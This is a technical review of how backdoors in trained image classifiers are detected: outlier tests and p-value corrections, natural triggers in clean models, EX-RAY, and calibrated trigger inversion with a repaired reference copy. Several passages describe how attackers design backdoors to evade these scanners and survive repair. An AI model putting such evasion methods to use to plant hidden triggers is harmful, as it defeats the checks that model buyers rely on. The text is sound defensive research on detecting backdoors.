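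The one-sided index also fails sooner than the ordinary index when several labels have small triggers. If three of the ten labels have a norm of 20, they make up most of the lower half. The one-sided index then falls to 0.67, below the cutoff of 2, while the ordinary index is still 3.11.

Chen and colleagues state that a cutoff of 2 gives a significance level of 0.05. But their test uses only the lower tail, where a cutoff of 2 gives a level of 2.3% and a 5% level requires a cutoff of 1.64. The level also applies to each class separately, so the one-sided rule does not correct for the number of classes.

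They report no false alarms and no missed backdoors on five benchmarks. They averaged ten runs of each experiment, but repeated runs on the same model do not add clean models, so the evidence on false alarms is as limited as in the 2019 study. The trojaned models scored between 3.15 and 6.91. If the cutoffs were corrected for the number of classes, four of the five would still count as trojaned. The fifth, which has 1,000 classes, scored 3.82 and would fall just below its cutoff of 3.88.

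### P-values for the most extreme class

A scanner's test can also account for the number of comparisons. In their 2019 paper, Xiang and colleagues calculate a p-value, the probability that a clean model would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. They look for backdoors with barely visible triggers, so they measure the size of a small change added to the whole picture. For every ordered pair of classes, they search for a change that makes the model classify at least 80% of the first class's pictures as the second class. A model with K classes has K(K − 1) such pairs, or 90 for CIFAR-10.

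They then take the reciprocal r of each size, so that the smallest change has the largest value. Let G(r) be the probability that a pair without a backdoor has a value of r or less. If the values are independent, all of them lie below the observed maximum with probability G(r_max)^(K(K − 1)), and the p-value is

p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K − 1))

The scanner reports a backdoor if p is below 0.05. Suppose only one clean pair in a thousand would exceed the largest value. That value would look very suspicious for a single pair, but across 90 pairs, p = 1 − 0.999^90, or 0.086, so the scanner classifies the model as clean.

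G is hard to estimate from the model under inspection because that model may contain a backdoor. Xiang and colleagues assume at most one target class. In a ten-class model, such a class can account for at most nine of the 90 pairs. They therefore set aside the nine largest values and fit a Gamma distribution, a skewed distribution for positive numbers, to the other 81.

In a clean model, however, the nine largest values are ordinary, and a curve fitted without them would have too short a tail, making the largest value look more unusual than it is. The researchers therefore treat the other 81 values as the part of a distribution that lies below the smallest of the nine, and work out the rest of the curve from that part.

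When the researchers fitted the curve to all 90 values instead of setting the largest aside, the share of trojaned models they detected fell from 92–100% to 44–52%, because the backdoor's own values had stretched the tail.

At a threshold of 0.05, none of the five versions of the test flagged any of the 25 clean models. Neural Cleanse had raised between one and seven false alarms on the same models. Zero false alarms on 25 models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 11%, so the result fits the intended 5% but doesn't prove it.

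Xiang and colleagues also tried a threshold of 0.2, which should flag about five of 25 clean models. The five versions each flagged between zero and two. They explain that the clean models had fewer values in the upper tail than a Gamma distribution would produce, so the p-values came out too high. This mismatch reduced false alarms, but clean models with a longer tail than the fitted curve would produce too many. A p-value threshold of 0.05 therefore guarantees a 5% false-positive rate only if the assumed curve is right.

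*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a version in two steps. For each possible target class c, it sets aside the K − 1 values for that class, fits the curve to all the others and calculates

p(c) = 1 − G(r_max of class c)^(K − 1)

It then takes the smallest of these K p-values and corrects for having chosen it:

p = 1 − (1 − smallest p(c))^K

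With ten classes, the smallest p(c) must be below about 0.0051 for the final value to be below 0.05. The cutoff of 2.6 for ten labels comes from the same correction.

Testing every pair takes a lot of computation, since GTSRB has 1,806 ordered pairs and YouTube Face has more than 1.6 million. In *MM-BD*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) compute only one value per class. For each class, they search for an input that gives the class the largest possible lead over the runner-up in the model's raw output scores. The input doesn't have to look like a real picture, so the method needs no clean data. They expect a backdoor's target class to have an unusually large lead, because the same trigger appears many times in training.

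They fit a Gamma distribution H to the leads of all the classes except the one with the largest lead, and calculate

p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K − 1)

With ten classes, the curve is fitted to only nine numbers. The description includes no adjustment for leaving out the largest value, which in a clean model belongs with the others. Without one, the fitted tail will tend to be too short and the p-value too low. Using K − 1 as the exponent, instead of the K appropriate for the largest of K independent values, lowers the p-value slightly further.

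Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested 100 clean models at a fixed threshold of 0.05. They also ran Neural Cleanse on the same models, using the threshold that gave it the best overall performance.

| Data | Classes | Clean models | Flagged by MM-BD | Flagged by Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 30 | 4 (13%) | 13 (43%) |
| GTSRB | 43 | 30 | 3 (10%) | 10 (33%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 14 (47%) |
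| TinyImageNet | 200 | 10 | 0 | 7 (70%) |

MM-BD flagged 7% of the clean models overall, close to the intended 5%. Its false alarms all came from the two datasets with the fewest classes, as one would expect if the short tail and the small number of values caused them. There are too few models to be sure, since even 4 flagged out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of 5%.

The Neural Cleanse results are weak evidence about the cutoff of 2 because the researchers chose a different threshold. They chose it partly to detect kinds of triggers that Neural Cleanse does not search for, which may have favoured a low threshold with many false alarms. They also gave the scanner only ten clean pictures per class for CIFAR-10 and one per class for the other datasets. A small pattern that works on a few pictures is easier to find than one that works on thousands.

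The comparison also included PT-RED, a pairwise detector, which flagged 7 of the 30 clean CIFAR-10 models. That is much worse than the earlier test's result of none out of 25, although here too the researchers had tuned the threshold for overall performance.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues also tried MM-BD outside image classification. It flagged none of ten clean speech classifiers but two of ten clean 3D point-cloud classifiers. They suspect that the point-cloud models contain natural triggers. Correcting for the number of classes can't remove false alarms caused by natural triggers, because the flagged class really is unusually easy to reach.

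### A fixed threshold for two classes

None of these repairs helps much with two classes. Once the scanner sets aside the suspicious class, only one value remains, which isn't enough to estimate a distribution. In *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) therefore test each class without comparing it with the others.

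Their method finds the smallest change it can that makes the model assign a picture from one class to the other class. It then adds the same change to the remaining pictures of the first class and counts how many also switch. It repeats the search from new starting points until no further pictures switch, then moves on to the next picture. The average share that switches estimates the expected transferability (ET). If ET is above 1/2, the other class is suspicious.

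Suppose there are 20 pictures. In a clean model, the change found for one picture might work on an average of 3 of the other 19, which gives an ET of 0.16. A backdoor's trigger works on nearly all pictures, so if the search finds it or something similar, the average might be 17 of 19, an ET of 0.89.

The threshold of 1/2 comes from a short calculation. Take two random pictures, X and Y, from the same class. Let M be the probability that each picture's change works on the other, and N the probability that neither does. By symmetry, the change for X works on Y as often as the change for Y works on X, and both probabilities equal ET. Adding them counts the cases where both work twice and the cases where only one works once, so

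2·ET = (1 − N) + M

ET = 1/2 + (M − N)/2

ET is therefore above 1/2 exactly when mutual success is more common than mutual failure. This is true for any model and any image size, so the threshold doesn't need to be adjusted for either.

To conclude from this calculation that clean models stay below 1/2, Xiang and colleagues also have to assume that N is likely to be at least 1/2 in a clean model, meaning that for most pairs of pictures neither change works on the other. Neither M nor ET can then exceed 1/2. They cite earlier experiments in which a single change that fooled a model on many pictures had to be much larger than the changes needed for individual pictures. They also prove that M approaches zero as the search gets closer to the smallest possible change for each picture.

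For a simplified problem with a linear classifier, they prove that ET cannot exceed 1/2 without a backdoor. For neural networks, the bound depends on the assumption about N. They report that the same threshold worked on six image datasets, which supports the assumption for the models they tested.

The method also works for models with more than two classes and for models with several backdoors, since a second backdoor does not affect the first one's score. But each additional class gives a clean model another chance to cross the threshold. A natural trigger can also violate the assumption about N. If one small pattern moves most pictures into another class, the change found for one picture will often work on the next, and ET can exceed 1/2 even though nobody planted a backdoor.

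## Why some classes of a clean model have small triggers

A clean class's norm depends on what the class looks like and on which other classes the model has to tell it apart from. Some clean classes have small norms because they are easy to imitate. The outlier tests described so far, including those that use p-values, don't account for this. They treat the norms of a model's clean classes as values from a single distribution, and under that assumption a norm far below the others is either a rare accident or the sign of a backdoor.

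Suppose label 1 in the ten-label example is such a class, with no backdoor and a norm of 33 instead of 20. The median is still 50 and the MAD is still 5, so the index is 17 / 7.41, or 2.29, and a scanner with a cutoff of 2 flags the label. With the corrected cutoff of 2.6, the scanner would not flag label 1, but it would still flag an easy class with a norm of 30, which has an index of 2.70.

### Classes that differ in one small detail

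The models in TrojAI's second round classify artificial traffic signs, usually a coloured shape with a symbol in the middle, pasted onto street photographs. In clean model #123, two of the classes are blue octagons that differ only in their small central symbols. When Liu and colleagues used ABS to search for a pattern that makes the model classify one sign as the other, it found a patch resembling the second sign's symbol. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse classified the model as trojaned. The patch was about as small as an injected trigger because the symbol is the only difference between the two signs.

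A natural trigger like this one may work only on pictures from one class, because adding the same symbol to a red triangle might not be enough to make the model classify it as a blue octagon. A scanner that looks for one pattern that works on all the other classes is therefore less likely to find it than a scanner that searches each pair of classes separately. A model with 25 classes has 600 ordered pairs, and one pair of nearly identical classes can be enough to cause a false alarm.

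Liu and colleagues also list the trigger sizes for all 90 ordered pairs of classes in a clean CIFAR-10 model. The sizes range from 24, between cats and dogs, to 92, with a median of 60. The next smallest, at 29, is between aeroplanes and ships, which often appear against a plain blue or grey background. Triggers seem to be smaller between classes that resemble each other more.

In one trojaned model, the backdoor connects cars and aeroplanes, and the trigger for that pair has a size of 21. The trigger between aeroplanes and ships has the same size in one direction, although nobody planted a backdoor there, so no cutoff on size could separate the two.

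### Classes with a compact feature

A class can also be easy to reach because the model relies on one small feature to recognise it. Liu and colleagues downloaded a clean model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They found a 25 by 25 pixel patch that resembles the eyes and beak of a junco, a small songbird. The model classified 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos when they had this patch in the top left corner.

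Some natural triggers work on pictures of almost anything. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports one in a clean VGG16 model trained on ImageNet. It changes about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, and sent 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures to a single class. Natural triggers like this lower a class's norm in Neural Cleanse, although the 99% success requirement would make the norm somewhat larger than the patch.

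Clean models other than the VGG16 model also have small triggers. Tao and colleagues searched 20 clean CIFAR-10 models for patches no larger than the injected triggers they used for comparison, trying five or six random target classes in each model. The best patch for each model succeeded on 76% to 96% of the test pictures.

Tao and colleagues trace these weaknesses mainly to the training data. They built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models at once, then tried them on five others with different network designs. Most of the triggers still moved more than 70% of the pictures to the target class. Retraining one network with different settings changed the success rates somewhat, and a smaller batch size lowered them by around 20%, but the triggers still worked on roughly half the pictures or more. They suspect the models learn the same low-level features from the same pictures. If so,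 a class that is easy to imitate in one model will often be easy to imitate in other models trained on that data, clean or trojaned.

### A generous limit on the search

Some scanners set a maximum trigger size and report a backdoor if any smaller pattern works as a trigger. With a limit of 3,200 pixels, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models from TrojAI's second round. It still flagged 218 of them (39%) with a limit of 900. Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of these clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from injected ones.

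The problem is worse for backdoors whose triggers are as large as ordinary objects. In one such attack, the composite attack, the trigger is the presence of two familiar things in one picture, such as a car and an aeroplane. To find these backdoors in CIFAR-10 models, Liu and colleagues let ABS change up to 600 of the 1,024 pixels. ABS detected all five trojaned models but also flagged all 20 clean ones. Many of the patterns from clean models looked like parts of their target classes. One for the dog class had dog-like features, and one for the deer class, from a similar test that allowed fewer pixel changes, resembled antlers.

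Neural Cleanse has no fixed pixel limit, but it can flag classes just as readily when a model's norms are close together. In the invented model with a narrow spread, it flags any class with a norm below about 47, although the median is 50.

The number of clean pictures also matters, since a pattern that works on a handful of pictures may not work on others. In the fourth round, the TrojAI organisers supplied only 2 to 5 clean pictures instead of 10 to 20. ABS flagged 355 of the 504 clean models (70%) when searching for patches of up to 1,200 pixels. In the third round it had flagged 208 of 504 (41%), even though it searched for patches of up to 1,600 pixels. The rounds differed in other ways, but Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to the shortage of pictures.

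### Natural triggers can be smaller than injected ones

Natural triggers can be smaller than injected ones, which makes trigger scanning less reliable. Tao and colleagues compare the natural trigger in the VGG16 model, which covered 0.9% of the picture, with an injected trigger in a poisoned ImageNet model, which covered 4.6%.

This comparison makes the problem for scanners look worse than it is. The 4.6% is the size of the trigger the attacker used, but a scanner measures the smallest pattern it can recover, which was much smaller in the two Trojan Attack models. The comparison also involves only one trigger of each kind, from two different models.

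Liu and colleagues compared triggers recovered from five clean and five trojaned CIFAR-10 models. The natural triggers had an average size of 25.8 and the injected ones 19. The scanner relies on injected triggers being smaller, but this gap is narrow compared with the range of 24 to 92 among the pairs of a single clean model.

### How EX-RAY recognises a natural trigger

If size cannot separate natural triggers from injected ones, a scanner can examine the trigger's features. Liu and colleagues developed EX-RAY to do this. Another scanner first finds a trigger that makes the model classify pictures from a victim class V as a target class T. EX-RAY then checks whether the trigger uses the same features that distinguish V from T in clean pictures.

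Reese and colleagues explain the idea with two people, Alex and Brian, whose faces differ only in the nose. Putting Brian's nose on a picture of Alex turns it into a picture of Brian, and vice versa. A trigger that turns Alex into Brian by changing the nose is natural, but one that does so with a purple polygon probably isn't.

EX-RAY makes the exchange inside the network, because the same object can appear in different places in different pictures and comparing pixels would be meaningless. Let a be the values that a picture of V produces at one of the network's later layers, and b the values that a picture of T produces there. A mask M holds one number between 0 and 1 for each neuron, which here means a whole feature map, the layer's record of where one feature appears in the picture. EX-RAY looks for the smallest mask for which the rest of the network gives these results:

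(1 − M)·a + M·b is classified as T

(1 − M)·b + M·a is classified as V

The two pictures exchange values where the mask is 1, keep their own where it is 0, and mix them where it is in between. The search starts with a mask of all 1s, which exchanges everything and so must swap the two classifications. It then shrinks the sum of the mask, with a heavy penalty whenever one of the swaps stops working. It pairs the available pictures of V and T at random to cover whole classes without testing every combination.

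The result, M₁, describes the difference between the two classes. EX-RAY then repeats the search with pictures of V and the same pictures with the trigger on them. This gives a second mask, M₂, which describes the features the trigger uses. The trigger counts as natural if

sum of min(M₁, M₂) > β × the smaller of sum(M₁) and sum(M₂)

where the minimum is taken neuron by neuron and β is 0.8. In other words, the overlap must exceed 80% of the smaller mask.

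Suppose a layer has five neurons and M₁ is (1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0). If a trigger's mask is (1, 0.8, 0, 0.2, 0), the overlap is 1.8. The smaller mask sums to 2, so the overlap needs to exceed 1.6. It does, so EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural. If the trigger's mask is (0, 0.5, 0, 1, 1), the overlap is only 0.5 but needs to exceed 2, so EX-RAY treats the trigger as injected.

Two searches can find different neurons that have the same effect, especially with few pictures. EX-RAY therefore also tests whether each mask can replace the other. It considers the trigger natural if exchanging the neurons in M₂ also swaps clean pictures of V and T, and exchanging those in M₁ also swaps V with and without the trigger. Each swap has to work on more than 80% of the pictures. EX-RAY classifies the whole model as clean only if every trigger the scanner found is natural.

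Both directions of the exchange matter because a trigger can work by hiding what makes a picture look like V, without adding much that looks like T. In one clean model, a natural trigger resembled the central symbol of the target sign. Masks that only had to turn V into T had just one neuron in common, so the trigger would have looked injected. Masks that had to work in both directions overlapped much more.

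Liu and colleagues also tried measuring how close the network's internal responses to the stamped pictures were to its responses to real pictures of T. A natural trigger should give a smaller distance than an injected one, but the distance was 0.74 for the clean model with the octagons and 0.59 for a trojaned model from the same round. A plain distance counts every neuron, including the many that respond differently for reasons unrelated to the choice between V and T.

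### What EX-RAY gains and loses

The table shows how many models ABS flagged before and after Liu and colleagues added EX-RAY. The polygon and patch triggers cover part of a picture, while the filter triggers alter all of it, like an Instagram filter. The two rows for each TrojAI round use the same clean models.

| Models and trigger type | Clean models | Wrongly flagged, before → after | Trojaned models | Detected, before → after |
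|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2, polygon | 552 | 218 → 19 | 276 | 254 → 198 |
| TrojAI round 2, filter | 552 | 293 → 32 | 276 | 260 → 204 |
| TrojAI round 3, polygon | 504 | 208 → 46 | 252 | 235 → 200 |
| TrojAI round 3, filter | 504 | 334 → 39 | 252 | 213 → 149 |
| TrojAI round 4, polygon | 504 | 355 → 53 | 143 | 137 → 105 |
| TrojAI round 4, filter | 504 | 376 → 46 | 361 | 331 → 242 |
| ImageNet, patch | 17 | 7 → 0 | 7 | 7 → 7 |

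EX-RAY removed between 78% and 100% of the false alarms, but it also missed up to 30% of the backdoors that ABS had caught. The largest loss was among the filter triggers in round 3.

For polygon triggers in round 2, adding EX-RAY to ABS lowered the false-positive rate from 39% to 3.4%, but it also lowered the detection rate from 92% to 72%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common trojaned models are. In a repository with 10 trojaned models among 1,000, ABS alone would raise about 400 alarms, of which 9 would be correct. With EX-RAY, it would raise about 41, of which 7 would be correct.

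EX-RAY also cut Neural Cleanse's false positives on the 552 clean round 2 models from 332 (60%) to 73 (13%). That rate is still high, and the number of trojaned models detected fell from 180 to 127. EX-RAY can only remove alarms, so it can't recover backdoors that the first scanner missed.

Liu and colleagues chose the trigger-size limits after studying the same models that appear in the table, which may make the results look better than they should. But EX-RAY also raised the AUC on separate test models that only the TrojAI organisers could access, from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in round 3 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4.

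EX-RAY misses a backdoor when the injected trigger consists of the target class's own features. In one trojaned model, the target and victim signs differed in their borders, which were red on the target and white on the victim. The injected trigger happened to be a red polygon, so its mask overlapped with the difference between the classes, and EX-RAY classified the trigger as natural.

EX-RAY can also fail to dismiss a false alarm. In one clean model, two signs were so similar, even in their central symbols, that almost any small disturbance could make the model mistake one for the other. The pattern that ABS found resembled neither sign and had little in common with the features that separate the two classes, so EX-RAY left the alarm in place. The rule is therefore least reliable for the closest pairs of classes, where natural triggers are also the smallest.

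An attacker who knows about EX-RAY can design a backdoor to evade it. Liu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models so that pictures with the trigger produced internal values like those of real target pictures. They could still detect these backdoors, but with more false alarms among 20 clean models, presumably because they had to loosen the rule. A moderate version of the attack raised the false-positive rate from 0 to 20% and lowered the model's accuracy by only one percentage point compared with the weakest version. A stronger version raised the rate to 65%, but accuracy fell from 89% to 82%, which a buyer might notice.

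### Clean models that most TrojAI teams misjudged

A false alarm from one scanner may reflect a weakness of that scanner, so Reese and colleagues looked for clean models that several teams' detectors misclassified. For each round up to the twelfth, they took every team's best detector and listed the clean models that at least half of these detectors classified as trojaned. They call these models candidates for "natural vulnerabilities" and avoid the term "natural trojans" because "trojan" implies intent.

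In nine of the twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were candidates. Round 2 had only 2 among its 72 clean test models. This is compatible with the estimate of up to 40% by Liu and colleagues, because that estimate concerns models with natural triggers that a scanner could mistake for injected ones, and the teams' best detectors had other ways to classify a model. Different detectors can also misclassify different models. A natural trigger therefore makes a false alarm likely only for a detector that relies almost entirely on trigger size.

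Reese and colleagues then found that, in several rounds, the candidates tended to have had stronger adversarial training, in which the developer trains a model on deliberately altered inputs so that small changes affect it less. In round 4, this was the only setting that differed significantly between the candidates and the other clean models. In round 5, where the models classified text, half of the 36 candidates were trained on just one of the 11 datasets, a set of grocery reviews.

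The link with adversarial training is surprising because IARPA introduced this training in round 3 to push the classes apart and suppress natural triggers. It does seem to do so. Liu and colleagues report a lower false-positive rate for ABS in round 3 than in round 2, and Tao and colleagues found that very strong adversarial training made the natural patches in an ImageNet model too large to count as triggers. But that model's accuracy was only 56%, compared with 76% for a normally trained one. Perhaps strong adversarial training also changes other properties that the detectors had learned to associate with backdoors. Reese and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, and many clean models with equally strong adversarial training gave the detectors no trouble.

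In a second experiment, they tried to create natural triggers for the round 11 traffic-sign models by optimising patches that covered 5 to 15% of the sign, similar to the polygon triggers in the trojaned models. After they excluded patches that reproduced a trojaned model's planted backdoor, clean and trojaned models were about equally vulnerable. The remaining patches were clearly weaker than planted triggers, which work almost every time. Small patches of plain noise did almost nothing, so the effect depended on what the patch contained as well as its presence.

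Reese and colleagues conclude from this that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack and that natural vulnerabilities did not distort the competition's scores. The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. Round 11 had only one candidate among 108 clean models, so it offered little evidence on whether the most vulnerable models cause the most false alarms. Its models also had defences against adversarial attacks. The ImageNet trigger with a success rate of nearly 94% shows that natural triggers can be much stronger in other models.

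### Is the alarm a mistake?

Liu and colleagues regard an alarm about a natural trigger as an error. Any model that can distinguish juncos from hummingbirds may confuse the two when a junco's beak appears in the wrong place. Liu and colleagues argue that neither the model nor its creator should be blamed for this. They compare backdoor scanners to virus scanners, which people would not use if they constantly raised false alarms. They advise against using a model with an injected backdoor at all, but a user can keep a model with a natural one and take precautions. They suggest that developers publish measures of how similar a model's classes are, so that users know which classes it might confuse.

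Tao and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, argue that natural triggers are as dangerous as injected ones. They compare natural triggers to bugs in ordinary software, which attackers exploit whether or not a programmer planted them. Their attacker needs only a copy of the clean model and a few sample pictures. Since triggers often transfer between models trained on the same data, a copy of a similar model might sometimes be enough. On this view, an alarm about a clean model is a useful warning. Wang and colleagues made a similar argument about the 23 extra labels in the YouTube Face model.

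A study of 56 clean models for images, text and computer code found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Neural Cleanse found 24 of the small-patch type, and the best existing scanner tested found 65. But the total depends on a broad definition. It includes patterns that replace half the picture with part of another image, which a person might well hesitate to classify too. These patterns succeeded 99.95% of the time on CIFAR-10 models.

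Later work treats natural triggers as a security problem. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) uses trigger inversion to search for natural backdoors in language models that process code, and attributes them to shortcuts that the models learn from ordinary training data. Reese and colleagues also warn that attackers could exploit such shortcuts. In their hypothetical example, a satellite image classifier has learned to associate football pitches with schools, so a military base could build a pitch to avoid recognition.

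The two sides agree that natural triggers exist and that some of them work, but they disagree about what a scanner is for. If a buyer wants to know whether a supplier sabotaged a model, a scanner that flags a clean model is wrong and may lead the buyer to accuse an honest supplier. A buyer who wants to know whether someone could fool the model with a sticker has reason to care about natural triggers too.

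The distinction between natural and injected triggers also matters when repairing a model. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five trojaned CIFAR-10 models to ignore the triggers that a scanner had found. The average size of the injected triggers grew from 19 to 97, which made the backdoor much harder to exploit. The average size of the natural triggers grew only from 25.8 to 60.2, and the clean models lost 2.8 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 1.0 for the trojaned models. This fits the idea that natural triggers use features the model needs for normal classification.

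Tao and colleagues had more success with a method that keeps generating new triggers during retraining. In one CIFAR-10 model, it reduced the success rate of natural patches from 95% to 27% and lowered accuracy from 93% to 91%. It did not help against patterns that replace half the picture. Tao and colleagues recommend retraining models this way as a routine part of development, so that developers would not have to decide whether each weakness was deliberate.

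The anomaly index is a poor guide even for someone who wants warnings about natural triggers, because it reflects how isolated a norm is, not how small it is. The norms themselves and the patterns' success rates on new pictures are better indicators of how easily someone could exploit the model.

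## Using a repaired copy of the model as its own reference

EX-RAY separates natural triggers from injected ones by the features they use. A scanner can also repair a copy of the model and see which triggers stop working. The defender fine-tunes the copy, or trains it a little further, on a small set of trusted pictures. Those pictures don't reinforce an injected backdoor, so it should weaken, while the features the model needs for ordinary pictures should remain. The scanner then looks for a pattern that works on the original but fails on the copy. A natural trigger should work on both, so the scanner excludes it.

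Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) call this method calibrated trigger inversion in *Pick your Poison*. They illustrate the problem with a pattern Neural Cleanse found that made a CIFAR-10 model classify nearly every picture as an aeroplane. The pattern resembles an aeroplane, and no attacker had planted it. A repaired copy still has to recognise aeroplanes, so it would probably make the same mistake, and the pattern would then no longer count as evidence of a backdoor.

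### Repairing the copy

The repair cannot target a particular trigger, because the scanner hasn't found one yet. Lukas and Kerschbaum instead change how the copy represents pictures internally. Before its final decision, the network turns each picture into a list of numbers, its latent representation, and pictures of similar classes have similar lists. The original stays frozen while training adjusts the copy to minimise

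error on trusted pictures + λ₁ · latent similarity + λ₂ · distance between the two models' parameters

The first term keeps the copy accurate, and the third keeps it close to the original. To compute the second term, the program averages the latent representations of each class and takes the direction from each average to every other. The second term is large if these directions are the same in both models, or if the class averages in the copy point in the same direction. Minimising this term forces the copy to rearrange its classes.

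Lukas and Kerschbaum expect clean images to move in this arrangement while images with the trigger stay where they are, far from the target class. They reason that someone who poisons training data controls what a model learns but not how its parameters encode it, so a similar set of parameters without the backdoor probably exists.

The defender stops the repair if accuracy on clean pictures falls by more than two percentage points. To choose the repair settings, the defender uses the trusted pictures to plant a known backdoor in the model and keeps the settings that best remove it.

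### Searching with two models

For each class c, the scanner starts from a random pattern T and adjusts it to minimise

loss(c, original(x with T)) + loss(y, copy(x with T))

where y is the correct label of picture x. The first term rewards patterns that make the original choose class c, and the second rewards patterns that leave the copy's answer correct. Unlike Neural Cleanse, the method has no charge for size in this loss, so a trigger that covers the whole picture is not at a disadvantage.

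The scanner then stamps the finished pattern onto test pictures and computes a score for the class:

score(c) = share the original assigns to c − share the copy assigns to c

The model's score is the highest score of any class. The scoring formula follows a figure caption in the paper, which describes the score as the difference between the success rates before and after repair. The printed algorithm instead subtracts the share of stamped pictures that the repaired copy classifies correctly, which cannot be right.

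Suppose an injected trigger sends 98% of pictures to class c in the original model but only 3% in the repaired copy, which classifies 94% of them correctly. The caption's version of the score gives 0.98 − 0.03 = 0.95, and the printed formula gives 0.98 − 0.94 = 0.04. Now suppose a natural trigger succeeds on 95% of pictures in the original and 88% in the copy, which classifies 8% of them correctly. The caption's version gives 0.95 − 0.88 = 0.07, and the printed formula gives 0.95 − 0.08 = 0.87. The printed formula would therefore rank the natural trigger far above the backdoor.

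Lukas and Kerschbaum believe that a difference in success rates is easier to interpret than a trigger norm and makes it easier to choose a threshold. The difference has the same range for every model, but they do not propose a cutoff. Taking the maximum also gives a clean model with 1,000 classes many more chances of a high score than one with ten.

### How well the scores separate clean and trojaned models

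The main tests used ResNet-18. Lukas and Kerschbaum trained 20 CIFAR-10 models for each number of poisoned images, but only three ImageNet models because they take more compute to train. They measured AUC on sets with equal numbers of clean and trojaned models. The trusted data was 1% of the training set for CIFAR-10 and 2.5% for ImageNet.

The table shows how often each trigger worked before and after the repair, and the AUC for detection. The patch is a picture of an apple that covers less than 1% of the image. The next two triggers are a faint overlay and a patch that the attacker partly hides during training.

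| Data | Trigger | Success before repair | Success after repair | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 100% | 3% | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faint overlay | 94% | 0% | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | Partly hidden patch | 100% | 0% | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial noise | 98% | 1% | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | Reflection | 38% | 3% | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | Warping | 29% | 4% | 0.65 |
| ImageNet | Patch | 97% | 4% | 0.97 |
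| ImageNet | Faint overlay | 56% | 5% | 0.95 |
| ImageNet | Partly hidden patch | 75% | 3% | 1.00 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial noise | 46% | 2% | 0.55 |
| ImageNet | Reflection | 74% | 1% | 1.00 |
| ImageNet | Warping | 20% | 1% | 0.63 |

The repair suppressed every trigger, yet detection on CIFAR-10 was mediocre. A trigger that works on all pictures before repair and on only 3% afterwards should score close to 1. If the search reliably found this trigger, and clean models had no comparable patterns, the AUC would also be close to 1. So the search must often miss the injected trigger, or find patterns in clean models that also work on the original model and fail on its repaired copy. The second explanation is plausible because the joint loss rewards any difference between the two models, whatever caused it.

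A scanner with an AUC of 0.76 may also miss most trojaned models if its cutoff is set to flag few clean ones. If the scores of clean and trojaned models followed bell curves with equal spread, a cutoff that flags 5% of clean models would catch only about 26% of trojaned ones. With an AUC of 0.97, it would catch about 84%. Lukas and Kerschbaum do not report a false-positive rate at any cutoff, so the real figures could be better or worse.

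The scanner barely beat chance at detecting adversarial noise on ImageNet. The attacker makes this trigger by computing a faint disturbance that pushes a picture towards a chosen class of a separate model. The scanner may struggle because it looks for one fixed pattern that works on all pictures. It also scored low on warping, which slightly distorts the whole picture, because that backdoor worked only 20% of the time.

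The AUC also depends on the number of poisoned pictures. With five in the CIFAR-10 training set, the patch worked 69% of the time, but the AUC was only 0.56. With 20, the success rate rose to 99% and the AUC to 0.80. The table's AUC of 0.76 comes from models with 50 poisoned pictures, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little. On ImageNet, 100 poisoned pictures gave a success rate of 3% and an AUC of 0.57, while 4,000 gave 93% and 0.96.

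Calibrated trigger inversion had a higher AUC than Neural Cleanse at every poisoning level tested. However, this version of Neural Cleanse scored each model by its smallest trigger norm, without dividing by the MAD. The result shows that the repaired copy helps more than raw trigger size does, but it doesn't test the anomaly index.

The ImageNet results need particular caution. A scanner guessing at random would rank three clean and three trojaned models perfectly one time in 20, although Lukas and Kerschbaum repeated the experiment three times. They also planted the backdoors by fine-tuning a clean, pretrained model, and they warn that models poisoned from the start of training may behave differently.

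### When a repaired copy is a valid reference

If the repair leaves the backdoor in place, the injected trigger works on both models and looks natural, so the scanner misses it. How much of the backdoor remains depends on the repair method. For the CIFAR-10 patch, with 1% trusted data, the method of Lukas and Kerschbaum reduced the trigger's success rate to 3%, and ordinary fine-tuning with a penalty on large parameters reduced it to 13%. Fine-Pruning, which removes parts of the network that clean pictures barely activate, left it at 69%. Neural Attention Distillation, which trains the model to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself, left it at 98%, so the repaired model would be useless as a reference.

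A partial repair can be enough for detection, because the scanner only needs a difference between the original model and the repaired copy. With 1% trusted data, Lukas and Kerschbaum could not remove most backdoors from CLIP without losing more than two points of accuracy, but they could still detect them reliably. They also designed an attack that splits its trigger into eight pieces, puts one piece on each poisoned picture, and then uses all eight together to activate the backdoor. This attack still worked at least 35% of the time after repair, but it was easy to detect.

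Their other attack, in which the attacker controls the whole training process, was harder to catch. It confines the backdoor to a small random subset of the parameters, so the repair would have to change exactly those parameters strongly. This backdoor still worked at least 75% of the time after repair, with an AUC of 0.66 or less. Lukas and Kerschbaum designed their defence for a developer who trains a model on web data, some of which may be poisoned. The method is much weaker against a supplier who controls training, which is the threat that the buyer of a finished model faces.

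A backdoor can survive a repair that disables its known trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) found that other patterns could still activate repaired backdoors more than 90% of the time, even when the original trigger did no better than chance. This is a bigger problem for someone who keeps the repaired model than for scanning, because a scanner can raise a correct alarm if it finds just one trigger that the repair disabled.

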